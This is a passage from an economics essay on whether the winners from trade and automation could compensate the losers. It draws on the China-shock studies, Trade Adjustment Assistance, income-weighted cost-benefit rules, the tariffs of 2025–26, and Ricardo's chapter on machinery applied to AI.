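where φ (phi) measures how progressive the system is and k sets the general level of taxes. If φ is 0, everyone pays the same rate, and if it is 1, everyone ends up with the same income. The formula fits the American data closely in every year from 1979 to 2007. Over that period φ fell from 0.241 to 0.147, so taxes and transfers became less progressive while incomes before tax became more unequal. The data on incomes came from about 3.5 million anonymised tax returns.

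The first correction uses an index of inequality that Anthony Atkinson proposed in 1970. The idea is to find the income which, if everyone received it, would be as good for society as the actual distribution. When η is not 1, this equivalent income is

(average of income^(1 − η))^(1/(1 − η))

When η is 1, the equivalent income is the geometric mean of incomes, which for two people is the square root of the product of their incomes. Atkinson's index is the percentage by which the equivalent income is below the average income.

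Suppose two people have incomes of 50 and 150. The average is 100, but the equivalent income when η is 1 is 86.6, so the index is 13.4%. If trade raises the incomes to 52 and 168, the average rises by 10% and the equivalent income by 7.9%. Both people are better off, but the increase in inequality reduces the measured gain by about a fifth.

The second correction measures output lost because progressive taxes discourage work. Trade can increase this loss by moving successful exporters into higher tax brackets. These taxes also discourage some people from paying the fixed cost of exporting.

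Antràs and colleagues set up the model to match the American economy of 2007, when trade (the average of exports and imports) was 7.7% of gross output. They then raised the cost of trading until that share fell to its 1979 level of 4.9%, and in a second experiment until trade stopped, while keeping the tax system and everyone's abilities the same. The differences between these economies and that of 2007 measure the gains from trade.

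| | Compared with 1979 levels of trade | Compared with no trade |
|---|---|---|
| Gain with every dollar counted equally | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Part of the gain eroded by inequality, if η is 1 | 23% | 23% |
| How much larger the gain would be with costless redistribution | about 10% | about 16% |

Antràs and colleagues conclude that greater inequality eroded about 20% of the gains from trade, and that the gains would have been about 15% larger if redistribution were costless. In the comparison with no trade, the first correction reduces the gain from 3.2% to about 2.5%. Even in that comparison, trade raised the Gini coefficient of disposable income, a common measure of inequality, by only 1.3%. But the gains from trade were also small, so a slight rise in inequality could remove a noticeable part of them.

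The first correction doesn't depend heavily on η. It removes 10% to 20% of the gains when η is 0.5 and no more than about a third when η is 2. It is far more sensitive to how the tax system responds to trade. Redistribution becomes more expensive as trade grows, so a government in the model may choose to redistribute less. When Antràs and colleagues allowed for this, φ fell only from 0.152 to 0.147 as trade rose from its 1979 level to its 2007 level, but the correction removed 82% of the gain. The less progressive taxes also increased output, which offset part of this loss.

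The model leaves out most of the harm that trade's critics worry about. Nobody in the model loses from trade, because cheaper goods always make up for any fall in relative earnings. It describes the long run, after workers have adjusted, so it includes no factory closures or years spent looking for work. All regions are identical, so it doesn't cover competition from countries with much lower wages. Antràs and colleagues acknowledge that some readers will see the results as a proof of concept, and that if the model had losers, a large enough η would turn the gains into a loss. The 20% is therefore an estimate of how much inequality matters when everyone gains, and can't be used to judge whether the gains outweigh the losses of workers whose jobs disappear.

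### What governments require

Official rules have moved unevenly towards counting distribution. In the United States, federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of major regulations since 1993, under guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) revised guidance from 2003. McKenney, in *Updating Circular A-4*, describes income weighting as one of the revision's main ways of expanding the analysis of distribution. Income weighting let agencies vary the value of a cost or benefit according to the income of the people affected. The revision did not account for the deadweight loss that redistribution through regulation can cause.

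According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new rules applied to proposed regulations from March 2024 and to the remaining final regulations from January 2025. The Trump administration rescinded them early in 2025 (Robinson, *Guidance Is Not Enough*), and OMB reinstated the 2003 version. The weights were in force for less than a year for proposed regulations and only weeks for the remaining final ones. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, which draws on his peer review of the draft, Cordes (2026) still supports a revision, with some caveats.

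Britain has moved the other way with a new edition of the Green Book, its guidance on public spending, published in February 2026. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026) explains that officials may no longer judge value for money by a single figure such as the ratio of benefits to costs. They must also consider who gains and loses, where the effects fall, the risks, and benefits that they can't express in money. A project can be good value even if its measured benefits are smaller than its costs, but officials should examine these projects especially closely.

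The new edition of the Green Book relies more on judgement than on a formula. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* describes it as giving stronger guidance to use distributional weights where they are relevant, while Webster's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) stresses that the underlying method of cost-benefit analysis hasn't changed. An official could therefore report an unweighted total and discuss the losers separately.

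Using weights also requires knowing who ends up with the benefits. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) reviews a method for weighting the benefits of transport projects and considers how those benefits pass into other markets. If a new railway line to a poor district raises rents there, for example, landlords may receive much of what passengers appear to gain. An analyst who weighted the time savings by the passengers' incomes would then overstate the benefit to the poor.

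### Are the weights arbitrary?

Critics of weighting can point out that the choice of η may decide the result, so an official who wanted a particular answer could often find a defensible value that gave it. Average income in the American data grew by 1.31% a year between 1979 and 2007. After adjusting for inequality and for the effort of earning the extra income, Antràs and colleagues found that welfare grew by 0.64% a year if η was 0.5 and by 0.24% if it was 1, but fell by 4.23% a year if it was 2. At that high value, the very lowest incomes dominate the calculation.

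Counting every dollar equally sets η at 0, which makes the result harder to manipulate but is still a value judgement. Hendren points out that the ordinary compensation test is mathematically the same as a weighted test in which everyone's weight is 1. Kaldor and Hicks could defend equal weights without comparing people because they imagined the gainers paying the losers. When nobody pays, a dollar gained by a rich buyer exactly cancels a dollar lost by a poor worker in the unweighted total. Few people would choose that rule if they had to state it openly, and none of the estimates of η cited above is 0.

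Governments already reject equal weights when they compare people who live at different times. The British discounting guidance assumes an η of 1, so if people are twice as rich in the future, an extra pound is worth half as much to them. It would be odd to apply that reasoning to a rich person born in 50 years but not to one alive today. A defender of equal weights can answer that taxes can redistribute money among people alive today, but that again depends on the government using them to do so.

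Income weights still leave out part of what losers complain about. Like an income tax, they don't depend on what a person used to earn. They count the income a displaced worker has lost, but add nothing for broken plans or for the unfairness of bearing a loss so that others can gain.

No value of η will satisfy everyone, so an analyst can report the break-even weight alongside the unweighted total and the incomes of those affected. For the import, the analyst would tell a minister that buyers on average incomes gain 100 and workers on half the average income lose 60. The break-even weight is 100/60, or about 1.67, so approving the import without compensation means valuing a worker's dollar at less than 1.67 times a buyer's.

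## What did workers lose from trade, and were they compensated?

The best-studied case of people losing from trade is the United States after 2000, when imports from China grew very quickly. The government had promised since 1962 to help workers who lost their jobs to imports.

### Why trade can lower wages

In 1941 Wolfgang Stolper and Paul Samuelson showed that opening to trade can make workers poorer while the country as a whole gains. Suppose a bolt of cloth takes four hours of labour and one hour of machine time, while a roll of paper takes one hour of labour and four of machine time. Labour and machines each cost $10 an hour, so both goods sell for $50. Imports then cut the price of cloth to $42.50. At the old wages and machine rents, cloth makers would lose money and shed many workers but few machines, while paper makers need mainly machines. Wages therefore fall to $8 and machine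 rents rise to $10.50, at which both industries break even (4 × 8 + 10.50 = 42.50, and 8 + 4 × 10.50 = 50). Cloth is now 15% cheaper, but wages are 20% lower, so workers can afford less of both goods. The country still gains, because it can get a bolt of cloth for 0.85 of a roll of paper instead of a whole roll. The owners of machines could compensate the workers and still be better off.

The theorem assumes two goods, two inputs and workers who can move freely between industries, but Rodrik explains in *A primer on trade and inequality* that its main conclusion holds much more widely. If a competitive economy opens to trade and continues to make the goods it imports, at least one group of workers or owners must lose, even after counting the cheaper imports. In theory, then, losses from trade can be permanent, even for workers who find new jobs.

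### Smaller tariffs, smaller gains

Rodrik also calculates that cutting a 40% tariff shifts about $5 of income between groups for each dollar of net gain. When the tariff starts at 10% or below, the figure is more than $20.

The textbook tariff example shows why. Suppose the world price is $2.50, so that the $1 tariff is 40%. With the same straight-line supply and demand curves, removing smaller tariffs would have these effects:

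| Tariff removed | Consumers gain | Firms and government lose | Net gain | Dollars moved per dollar of net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% ($1) | $275 | $225 | $50 | 5 |
| 20% (50 cents) | $143.75 | $131.25 | $12.50 | 11 |
| 10% (25 cents) | $73.44 | $70.31 | $3.13 | 23 |

The last column is the sum of the gains and losses, halved to avoid counting each dollar twice, then divided by the net gain. Halving the tariff roughly halves the income transferred but cuts the net gain to a quarter of its size.

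Compensation therefore becomes harder to afford as trade becomes freer. For the 40% tariff, the limit found earlier was 22 cents of waste per dollar of compensation. For the 10% tariff, it is about 4 cents. Rodrik similarly calculates that when $10 is redistributed for every $1 of gain, wasting 10 cents per dollar redistributed uses up the entire gain.

### What Chinese imports did to places and people

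Congress granted China permanent normal trade relations in 2000, and China joined the World Trade Organization the next year. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) describes the pressure this put on entire industries, such as textiles and furniture. China's share of the manufactured goods Americans used rose from 2.0% in 2000 to 7.9% in 2007.

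Many economists had expected workers to adjust by moving to other industries or other parts of the country. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) tested this by comparing commuting zones, areas in which most people both live and work. A zone's exposure to Chinese competition depended on which industries its people worked in. A town that made furniture was far more exposed than one that made goods China hardly exported.

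Imports can also rise because Americans want more of a product, which would help domestic producers too. The three economists therefore looked at China's exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan. If China sold more furniture to all of them, the likely cause was a change in China rather than in American tastes.

*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021) followed the effects of Chinese import competition to 2019. The competition had reduced manufacturing employment by 1.54% of the population, 55% of the observed change. Exposed places still had lower employment rates and lower incomes per person in 2019, although the growth in Chinese competition had levelled off around 2010.

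These studies could not show whether the people in a place were the same ones as before. In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used earnings records from 43 states to follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019. They report the effect of one standard deviation of extra exposure, roughly the difference between an average zone and a heavily exposed one.

| Effect of extra exposure | By 2010 | By 2019 |
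|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs, as a share of the working-age population in 2000 | −0.8 points | −1.4 points |
| Other jobs, as a share of the same population | +0.5 points | +3.5 points |
| Share of current working-age population in work | −1.4 points | about −1 point |

The 1.4-point drop amounts to about one in seven manufacturing jobs. Other employers eventually created more than enough jobs to replace them, mostly in health care, schools, shops and restaurants. But the share of people in work stayed lower because the population of exposed places also grew faster.

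Most of the new jobs went to people who had not lost the old ones. Many went to people who had been under 18 in 2000 and to immigrants in their first American job. Women accounted for about three-quarters of the net increase in employment, all of which was in industries that pay less than average for similar workers.

Workers who were in manufacturing in 2000 did worse. By 2010, the extra exposure had lowered their employment rate by about one percentage point. Most of this gap had closed by 2019, but many were in different jobs. The share still working in local factories was 1.2 points lower than in less exposed zones, and the share in other local jobs was 2.5 points higher. These workers also became less likely to take a job in another zone, contrary to what economists expected.

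Low earners suffered most. Factory workers who started in the bottom third of the earnings distribution were less likely to reach the top third, and those in the middle were more likely to fall to the bottom. High earners fell behind at first but had nearly caught up by 2019. These figures average all factory workers in a zone, including many whose employers never competed with China, so they understate the harm to those most directly affected. *Trade Adjustment* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2014) compares workers by industry instead. Those who worked in 1991 in industries where imports later surged earned less in total over the next 16 years and were more likely to receive disability benefits.

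This evidence counts against Hicks's argument that gains and losses even out over many changes. The workers who lost most were already poorly paid, and when new jobs appeared a decade later, most went to other people.

### Did the country gain?

Comparing places shows how much worse those exposed to imports did than the others, but not whether the country as a whole gained. Suppose a tenth of households live in a furniture town, where imports cut earnings by $1,200 a year per household, while cheaper goods save every household in the country $500 a year. Each household in the town is $700 worse off, every other household is $500 better off, and the average household gains $380. Comparing the town with the rest of the country shows a gap of $1,200 per household. The gap would be the same if cheaper goods saved each household only $50 and the average household lost $70.

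Autor and colleagues say their estimates leave out effects that hit all places equally or spread from one place to another. A critic writing for AEI, a Washington think tank, says opponents of trade have widely misunderstood the research.

A national estimate requires a model of the whole economy. In *Slicing the Pie*, Galle, Rodriguez-Clare and Yi (2023) built one in which people are better at some kinds of work than others, so a furniture maker who has to change industry usually takes a pay cut. They used the fall in earnings in exposed zones to estimate how hard it is to switch industries. They found that China's growth made Americans better off on average, but that the worst-hit zones lost up to four times the average gain.

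Galle and colleagues' 2021 draft, which put the largest loss at five times the average gain, estimated a national gain of 0.22%. Results for individual zones ranged from a loss of 1.42% to a gain of 1.64%, and 15.9% of the population lived in zones that lost. Poorer zones did slightly worse than richer ones, but giving their losses extra weight only reduced the national gain to about 0.19%.

On these figures, the gainers could have compensated the losing zones. If everyone in those zones had average income and suffered the maximum loss of 1.42%, their losses would come to about 0.23% of national income (15.9% × 1.42%), and everyone else must have had gains totaling about 0.45%. The gainers could then have afforded full compensation as long as delivering each dollar cost them less than about $2. If the losses were smaller, that limit would be higher.

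Rodrik's ratios suggest a much tighter limit, but they describe the removal of a tariff, which costs the government revenue. China's exports grew mainly because of reforms inside China. If the world price in the textbook example fell by $1 with no tariff in place, consumers would gain $275, firms would lose $125 and the government would lose nothing. The net gain would be $150 instead of $50, and less than $1.50 would change hands for each dollar of net gain.

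The model averages over everyone in a zone, so it counts a laid-off worker in a prosperous city as part of a group that gained. Compensating individuals would cost more than compensating zones. The model also relies on workers moving between industries, and Autor and colleagues found in 2025 that former factory workers made few such moves. Galle and colleagues added unemployment to the model and got similar results. Neither version counts the increases in child poverty and in deaths from risky behaviour that other researchers have found in places exposed to trade.

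The case that the United States gained from Chinese imports is therefore reasonable but depends on models, while the evidence that particular places and workers lost comes from direct comparisons. The national gain has to be estimated with models because nobody can observe the same country without the imports, so this difference in evidence doesn't make the gain less real.

### What did the losers receive?

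President John F. Kennedy wanted to cut tariffs and said workers hurt by foreign competition "should not be required to bear the full brunt of the impact". In 1962 Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered workers who lost their jobs to imports up to 75% of their old wage for a year, along with free training.

Leibenluft (2026) reports in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* that officials then approved none of the 26 applications they received in more than six years. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration was stricter, and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in the following two years.

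The programme was still small when Chinese imports surged. Each year between 2004 and 2006, about 130,000 workers qualified and fewer than 50,000 started training. By comparison, Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimate that Chinese competition eliminated as many as 2 million jobs in the early to mid-2000s.

Rodrik gives a political reason why governments neglect compensation. A government may need the support of likely losers to sign a trade agreement, so it promises to compensate them. Once it has signed an agreement that is hard to reverse, it has little reason to keep the promise.

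Workers received far more from general welfare programmes than from adjustment assistance. Autor and colleagues found in 2013 that disability payments in exposed zones rose by over thirty times as much as adjustment assistance. All government transfers rose by about a hundred times as much, but the increase was still far less than the income households had lost.

Disability benefits are also an expensive way to compensate someone for losing a job. People generally lose the benefits if they go back to work and earn much, so many never go back. In an early draft of the 2013 study, the three economists estimated that, in the medium run, the efficiency loss from the extra use of public benefits was of the same order of magnitude as American consumers' gains from trade with China.

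#### Did adjustment assistance work?

Evaluators long thought that Trade Adjustment Assistance did little for the workers it reached. The most cited study, which the research firm Mathematica did for the Labor Department in 2012, compared participants with other unemployed workers. After four years, the participants had nearly caught up in pay and employment, but they had not recovered the earnings they gave up while training. The study estimated the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant.

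Participants may have had worse prospects to begin with, which would make the programme look less useful than it was. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman addressed this by comparing similar workers whose applications went to lenient or strict Labor Department investigators. Some investigators approved applications much more readily than others, and which of them handled a case was close to random. According to Leibenluft, Hyman found that retrained workers gave up about $10,000 while training but earned about $50,000 more over ten years.

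Hyman's result is more convincing than Mathematica's because the comparison is fairer and covers ten years instead of four, and Mathematica's four years included a deep recession. But a worker whose pay drops from $50,000 to $35,000 a year loses $150,000 over ten years, so even a successful programme would have made up only a third of that.

#### Wage insurance

Workers aged 50 or over could choose wage insurance instead of training. If their new job paid less than their old one, the government paid half the difference for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000. The worker in the last example would have received $7,500 in the first year and $2,500 in the second, a third of what they lost in those two years.

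Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared people who were just over 50 when they lost their jobs with people who were just under. Disability rules also become more generous at 50, which discourages work, so the researchers measured that effect among workers whose firms had been refused assistance and removed it from the comparison.

Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years and increased total earnings over four years by more than $18,000, not counting the insurance payments. Workers just too young to qualify earned an average of $68,630 over those four years. Most of the gain came from going back to work sooner. Hyman and colleagues found no sign that the insurance pushed people into worse jobs, but it didn't help them move into growing industries.

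The government's savings on unemployment benefits and its extra tax revenue together exceeded the cost of the payments, so in this case compensation did not reduce the gains from trade. The result may not hold for a much larger scheme, because insured workers might take jobs that other people would have filled. It also comes from workers near age 50, who had less time than younger people to benefit from retraining.

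#### Compensation in Europe

European governments mostly rely on general unemployment benefits and job programmes, which, as Rodrik notes, tend to be more generous than American ones. In 2006 the European Union also set up a Globalisation Adjustment Fund, which helps pay for retraining and job searches after mass layoffs but does not make up lost wages. Since 2021 layoffs have normally had to involve at least 200 lost jobs to qualify, but they no longer have to be caused by trade.

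Germany tried wage insurance for displaced workers aged 50 or over. It paid half of the lost earnings in the first year and 30% in the second. Few people used it, perhaps because they had to apply before they started the new job.

#### The American programme today

Trade Adjustment Assistance has been closing since its legal authority ran out on 1 July 2022. The U.S. Department of Labor can't accept new petitions, and only workers who qualified and lost their jobs before that date can still get help. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), Congress has continued to fund their benefits. The department said the closure would affect nearly 100,000 workers a year.

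In March 2026, 29 House Democrats sponsored the *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026), a bill to revive the programme. It was still in committee in September. For now, someone who loses a job to imports gets the same help as any other unemployed American.

### Do textbooks hide the losers?

In 2012 the University of Chicago asked a panel of prominent economists whether free trade improves efficiency and brings long-run gains larger than any losses. Glick and Lozada report that nobody on the panel disagreed. They argue that this confidence rests on the assumption, rarely stated in textbooks, that a dollar gained by one person cancels a dollar lost by another even if nobody compensates the loser.

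Samuelson's own theorem showed that trade could make workers as a whole poorer. But in the 1961 edition of his textbook, which thousands of students used, he granted this argument only an "iota of possible truth". He thought labour as a whole would probably share in the gains, and gave no evidence. In 2004 he took a different view, writing that most economists were "dead wrong" to think that a country's winnings from trade must exceed its losses.

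Glick and Lozada compare Kaldor's reasoning to taking a car from a dealer without paying, on the grounds that a sale would have left both sides better off. They want economists to report what a policy does to each group and leave the overall judgement to public debate. They acknowledge that some textbooks, including one by Paul Krugman and Maurice Obstfeld, treat the issue more carefully.

Supporters of free trade can fairly reply that the panel's members gave their opinion on whether total gains exceed total losses, and that the estimates for China are consistent with that opinion. Economists can agree on that question and still disagree about whether the losers should have been paid. Supporters can also point out that Chinese competition lowered prices for consumers across the country, a benefit that studies of local jobs leave out.

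Another objection is that trade barriers also harm people. In a reply to Rodrik, the Mercatus Center's *International Freedom and Trade* discusses a barrier that gives Nicholas $200 and costs John $300. Keeping the barrier to spare Nicholas the loss of $200 makes John pay $300.

This is a strong reply to people who treat existing protection as the fair starting point. It is a weaker reason to leave Nicholas uncompensated, because John could give him $200 and still be $100 ahead. If John pays nothing, approving the removal of protection means valuing a dollar for Nicholas at less than 1.5 times a dollar for John. That may well be right if Nicholas owns a steel company, and wrong if he is a laid-off weaver.

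### The tariffs of 2025–26

In April 2025 the United States announced tariffs of at least 10% on imports from nearly every country. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency law used to impose many of them didn't authorise tariffs, and the government turned to other laws to replace those tariffs. Separate tariffs on goods such as steel and cars stayed in place.

The compensation test applies in the same way to imposing a tariff as to removing one. In the textbook example, imposing the $1 tariff gives domestic firms $125 and the treasury $100 but costs consumers $275, so it fails the test because the gains are $50 less than the losses.

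A tariff can pass the Kaldor-Hicks test within the importing country if foreign sellers cut their prices to keep their customers. Suppose they absorb 25 cents of a $1 tariff, so the shop price rises by only 75 cents. Consumers then lose about $211, domestic firms gain $89 and the treasury collects $125. The importing country gains $3 overall, but foreign sellers lose about $41.

Studies of recent US tariffs suggest that American importers, wholesalers, retailers and consumers have borne most of the cost. A national gain is therefore unlikely but still possible, because in the example the country breaks even once foreign sellers absorb about 24% of the tariff. Other countries can also retaliate with their own tariffs, which may leave everyone worse off.

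Tariffs mainly benefit the protected firms, some of their workers and the treasury. Consumers lose, and so do firms that buy the protected goods. The Mercatus Center points out that President Trump's earlier steel tariffs helped steelmakers but hurt firms and workers in the many industries that use steel.

Some supporters of tariffs see them as compensation for jobs lost to earlier imports. In a 2025 review of the research, Autor and colleagues find little support for this, because earlier tariffs do not seem to have reduced joblessness in the places that needed help. Even if factories return, most of the workers who lost out won't benefit. Someone who was 45 when China joined the World Trade Organization was nearly 70 when the new tariffs began. Creating jobs for younger people may be worthwhile, but it doesn't compensate the workers who lost theirs.

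Compensating workers through adjustment programmes may be a better way to meet the demand for protection. Leibenluft cites research by Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc, who found that counties with a history of successful applications for Trade Adjustment Assistance filed fewer requests for tariffs. Rejected applications had no such effect.

Economists who follow the Kaldor-Hicks standard are consistent when they support removing a tariff and oppose imposing it, because both judgments rest on the same comparison of gains and losses. Neither change is a Pareto improvement. People who object to removing tariffs because the losers aren't compensated should object to new tariffs for the same reason. In the textbook example, the treasury could give consumers the $100 it collects, but this would cover little more than a third of their loss. Importers have sought refunds of the tariffs that the Supreme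 Court struck down, but a refund doesn't help shoppers unless the importer passes it on.

Distributional weights can justify a tariff that fails the unweighted test. Suppose a dollar of tariff revenue counts the same as a dollar for consumers. The $1 tariff then breaks even if a dollar for the protected firms and their workers counts 1.4 times as much. For a 25-cent tariff, the break-even weight is only about 1.12, because smaller tariffs transfer more income for each dollar they waste. But weights can also make a tariff look worse, since much of the $125 may go to shareholders, while many of the people who pay more for clothes and food are poor.

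One good reason to worry more about removing a tariff than about imposing one is that a few people often lose their livelihoods when a tariff is removed, while the cost of a new tariff usually spreads over millions of shoppers, each of whom loses little. But this depends on how concentrated the losses are, and new tariffs can also cause large individual losses. If a factory closes because a tariff has made the steel it uses too expensive, its workers have as strong a claim to compensation as workers whose factory closed because of imports.

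## Does the case for free trade carry over to machines?

Economists often explain trade by comparing it to a machine. In a well-known story from James Ingram's 1966 textbook *International Economic Problems*, an inventor claims to have found a secret process for turning farm produce and raw materials into cheap manufactured goods. The public admires the inventor until it learns that the inventor's factory is a port that exports the produce and imports the goods.

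In the bread and cloth example, opening to trade let the country swap a unit of bread for two of cloth, and its producers switched from making 100 units of each good to 120 of bread and 70 of cloth. By exporting 20 units of bread, the country ended up with 100 units of bread and 110 of cloth. A machine that turned each unit of bread into two of cloth would have the same result. Weavers would lose as much as they did from trade, and buyers would gain as much. Neither change would be a Pareto improvement, and if one passes the compensation test, so does the other. Jacquet and Lehmann therefore apply a single theorem to tariff cuts and new technology.

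Someone who welcomes the machine but not the import, or the reverse, therefore needs a reason other than the amounts gained and lost.

### Where trade and machines differ

When a legislature cuts a tariff, as Parliament did in repealing the Corn Laws, it knows the date and the industries affected, so it can put compensation in the same law. An invention such as the power loom usually needs no government's permission, and thousands of firms decide separately whether to buy it. Many changes in trade also happen without the approval of the government whose industries they affect. China's exports grew mainly because of reforms that no American official approved, and American furniture makers could foresee them no better than weavers foresaw the loom. Hicks's suggestion that people should allow for the risk of inventions, whatever its merits, therefore applies about equally to sudden competition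 from abroad.

An invention can also create a monopoly. Competing importers pass a lower price on to buyers, but an inventor with a patent can keep most of the gain. Suppose a machine is worth 100 to buyers and costs workers 60, like the import in the earlier example, and the inventor charges licence fees of 90. Buyers then gain only 10, although the total gain is unchanged. Taxing one company may be easier than taxing millions of shoppers, but a monopolist usually earns more by selling less, so part of the 100 may be lost.

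*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which workers such as engineers build the AI that replaces other workers. A monopolist charges more for AI than competing firms would, so AI displaces fewer people but leaves a smaller gain to share. When AI first spreads, the monopolist's profits grow more slowly than the displaced workers' losses, and a tax on profits alone can't cover those losses. Later, the profits exceed the losses.

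Trade also creates some demand for labour automatically. Foreigners sell cloth because they want to buy something, now or later, so imports tend to support jobs in export industries. Building and powering a machine takes labour too, but not necessarily much. If a machine can do many kinds of work, it may also take over the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise have moved to. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues estimated in *GPTs are GPTs* (2024) that about 80% of American workers have jobs in which language models could affect at least a tenth of their tasks.

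The usual reply is that people always have a comparative advantage in something. Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026), a newsletter essay, supposes that AI is 100 times as productive as a person at coding and 10 times as productive at caring for people. Each hour AI spends on care is an hour not spent on coding, where its advantage is greater, so it makes sense to leave the care to people. This argument shows that people would still have work, but not that it would pay well. If an hour of AI cost $20 and there was plenty of it, nobody would pay a person more than $2 an hour for care of the same quality. The essay accepts that wages may fall.

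Finally, a government's taxes, patents and research grants affect which machines are profitable to develop, whereas it can't choose which goods the rest of the world will sell cheaply. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25%, and equipment and software at only about 5% after the tax cuts of 2017. This gap encourages firms to look for ways to replace workers rather than make them more productive. Someone could therefore support all existing inventions and still want future ones to be different.

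### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage is still the usual starting point for defending free trade, and at first he thought that machines also benefited every class. In an early essay quoted in *Ricardo on Machinery* (Freni and Salvadori, 2016), he wrote that improved machinery has "a decided tendency to raise the real wages of labour". If stocking makers could produce four times as many stockings, but people wanted only twice as many, half the makers would have to leave the trade. Ricardo believed that they would be hired with the same capital to make something else.

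Ricardo withdrew this view in "On Machinery", a chapter added in 1821 to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. In it he describes a capitalist who owns £7,000 worth of buildings and tools and £13,000 worth of food and other necessities. The necessities support his workers for a year, during which they produce £15,000 worth of new ones. He replaces the £13,000 and keeps a profit of £2,000.

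For one year, the capitalist has half of his workers build a machine, which is worth £7,500 when finished. The other half produce £7,500 worth of necessities. He takes his usual profit of £2,000, which leaves only £5,500 for the next year's wages.

| | Before the machine | While workers build it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
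| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

The capitalist is still worth £20,000 and earns the same profit, which buys more if the machine makes goods cheaper. But his output has halved, and he can employ fewer than half as many workers. Ricardo concluded that the workers' belief that machines often harm them "is not founded on prejudice and error".

Nassau Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), reduced the argument to two cases. Machines can lower wages if people build them instead of making the goods that workers live on, or if the machines consume more of those goods than they produce. Ricardo's own example of the second case was a farmer who stops feeding 50 of his 100 men and feeds horses instead.

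Ricardo still opposed discouraging machines. He thought inventions usually spread gradually and that cheaper goods would help capitalists save, which would eventually create new jobs. If a country kept machines out, its capital would go abroad and employ nobody at home. He also accepted that all classes would gain if total output did not fall after a machine was introduced.

Ricardo's example depends on assumptions he left unstated. Freni and Salvadori show that it works if the machine is useful only on land better than the worst land in use. The extra crop then goes to landlords as higher rent. If the extra crop is worth at least £8,250 and the landlords spend it on a luxury made entirely by hand, the luxury trade can employ everyone who lost a job on the farms.

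If the displaced workers stay idle, Ricardo's machine fails the compensation test, because workers lose £7,500 a year and the capitalist gains far less. Knut Wicksell argued in 1901 that the displaced workers would instead compete for jobs and push wages down until some employers found it profitable to go back to the old methods. Workers as a group would be poorer, but total output could not fall, so on his view the gainers could afford to compensate the losers.

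Samuelson (1988), in *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery*, sided with Ricardo. Ricardo assumed that population adjusts until wages are just enough to live on. When a machine reduces the demand for labour, the population shrinks, and total output falls even though rents and interest rise. Samuelson showed that this can happen in a market where everyone who wants a job has one, so Wicksell was wrong to think that efficiency rules out a fall in output. The compensation test is hard to apply to this case because some of the losers have died or were never born.

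Wicksell's argument fits modern economies better, because population no longer falls whenever wages do. But it holds only if wages fall far and fast enough for everyone to find work.

### When a machine could benefit everyone

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz examined this question for AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2019). They found that a labour-saving innovation can always leave everyone better off if markets work well and redistribution costs nothing. This is because people can still use the old technique, and the gains-from-trade theorem relies on the same reasoning.

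If redistribution is costly, the result depends on how large the losses are and what the government can tax. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that an innovation often brings windfalls to people such as the owners of land or other scarce resources that the technology needs. Taxing these windfalls distorts few decisions. Governments could also shorten patents so that competition lowers prices sooner and more of the gain reaches workers as consumers, but this would weaken the incentive to invent.

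Jackson and Kanik give a more detailed version of the optimistic result. In their model, AI lowers the pay of workers it can replace, such as routine coders. Pay rises in line with national income for workers who are neither replaced by AI nor needed to produce it, such as nurses and managers, and it rises faster for AI engineers. A tax on the engineers can make every group better off. However, the model assumes that people supply the same amount of labour whatever they earn, so taxing wages causes no loss of efficiency.

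Market failures are a more serious problem, because they can eliminate the gain that a government would have shared out. In one of Korinek and Stiglitz's examples, employers pay more than it takes to attract workers, so that workers will value their jobs and not shirk. Displaced workers can't get hired by offering to work for less, since employers expect them to shirk at lower pay. Wicksell's adjustment is then incomplete, and some people remain unemployed. In another example, machines replace workers faster than workers change occupations.

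### How automation can fail the compensation test

A firm decides whether to automate a job by comparing the machine with the worker's wage. The compensation test requires a different comparison. Let w be the wage, c the yearly cost of a machine that does the same work, and v what the worker can earn, and produce, in the next best job. The firm and its customers gain w − c, and the worker loses w − v. The total is

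(w − c) − (w − v) = v − c

Automating the job passes the Kaldor-Hicks test only if the machine costs less than the worker would produce elsewhere. Suppose a worker earns $50,000, the machine costs $48,000 and the worker's next job pays $35,000. The firm saves $2,000 and the worker loses $15,000, so the change fails by $13,000. If the machine cost only $10,000, the firm would save $40,000 and the worker would still lose $15,000, so the change would pass by $25,000.

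A machine that is barely worth buying is therefore the most likely to fail the Kaldor-Hicks test. An import that costs $48,000 would fail in the same way. Glick and Lozada found that the textbook tariff diagram leaves out the worker's lost pay.

Acemoglu and Restrepo call a technology "so-so" if it displaces workers but makes production only slightly cheaper. In their theory, production consists of many tasks. Automation takes some of those tasks away from workers, which lowers the demand for labour, but it also makes production cheaper, which lets the economy grow and raises the demand for labour in the remaining tasks. A self-checkout till takes over a cashier's work but saves the shop little, so it creates little demand for other workers. A machine that saves much more can displace as many people and still raise pay, because it increases the demand for labour in other tasks by more.

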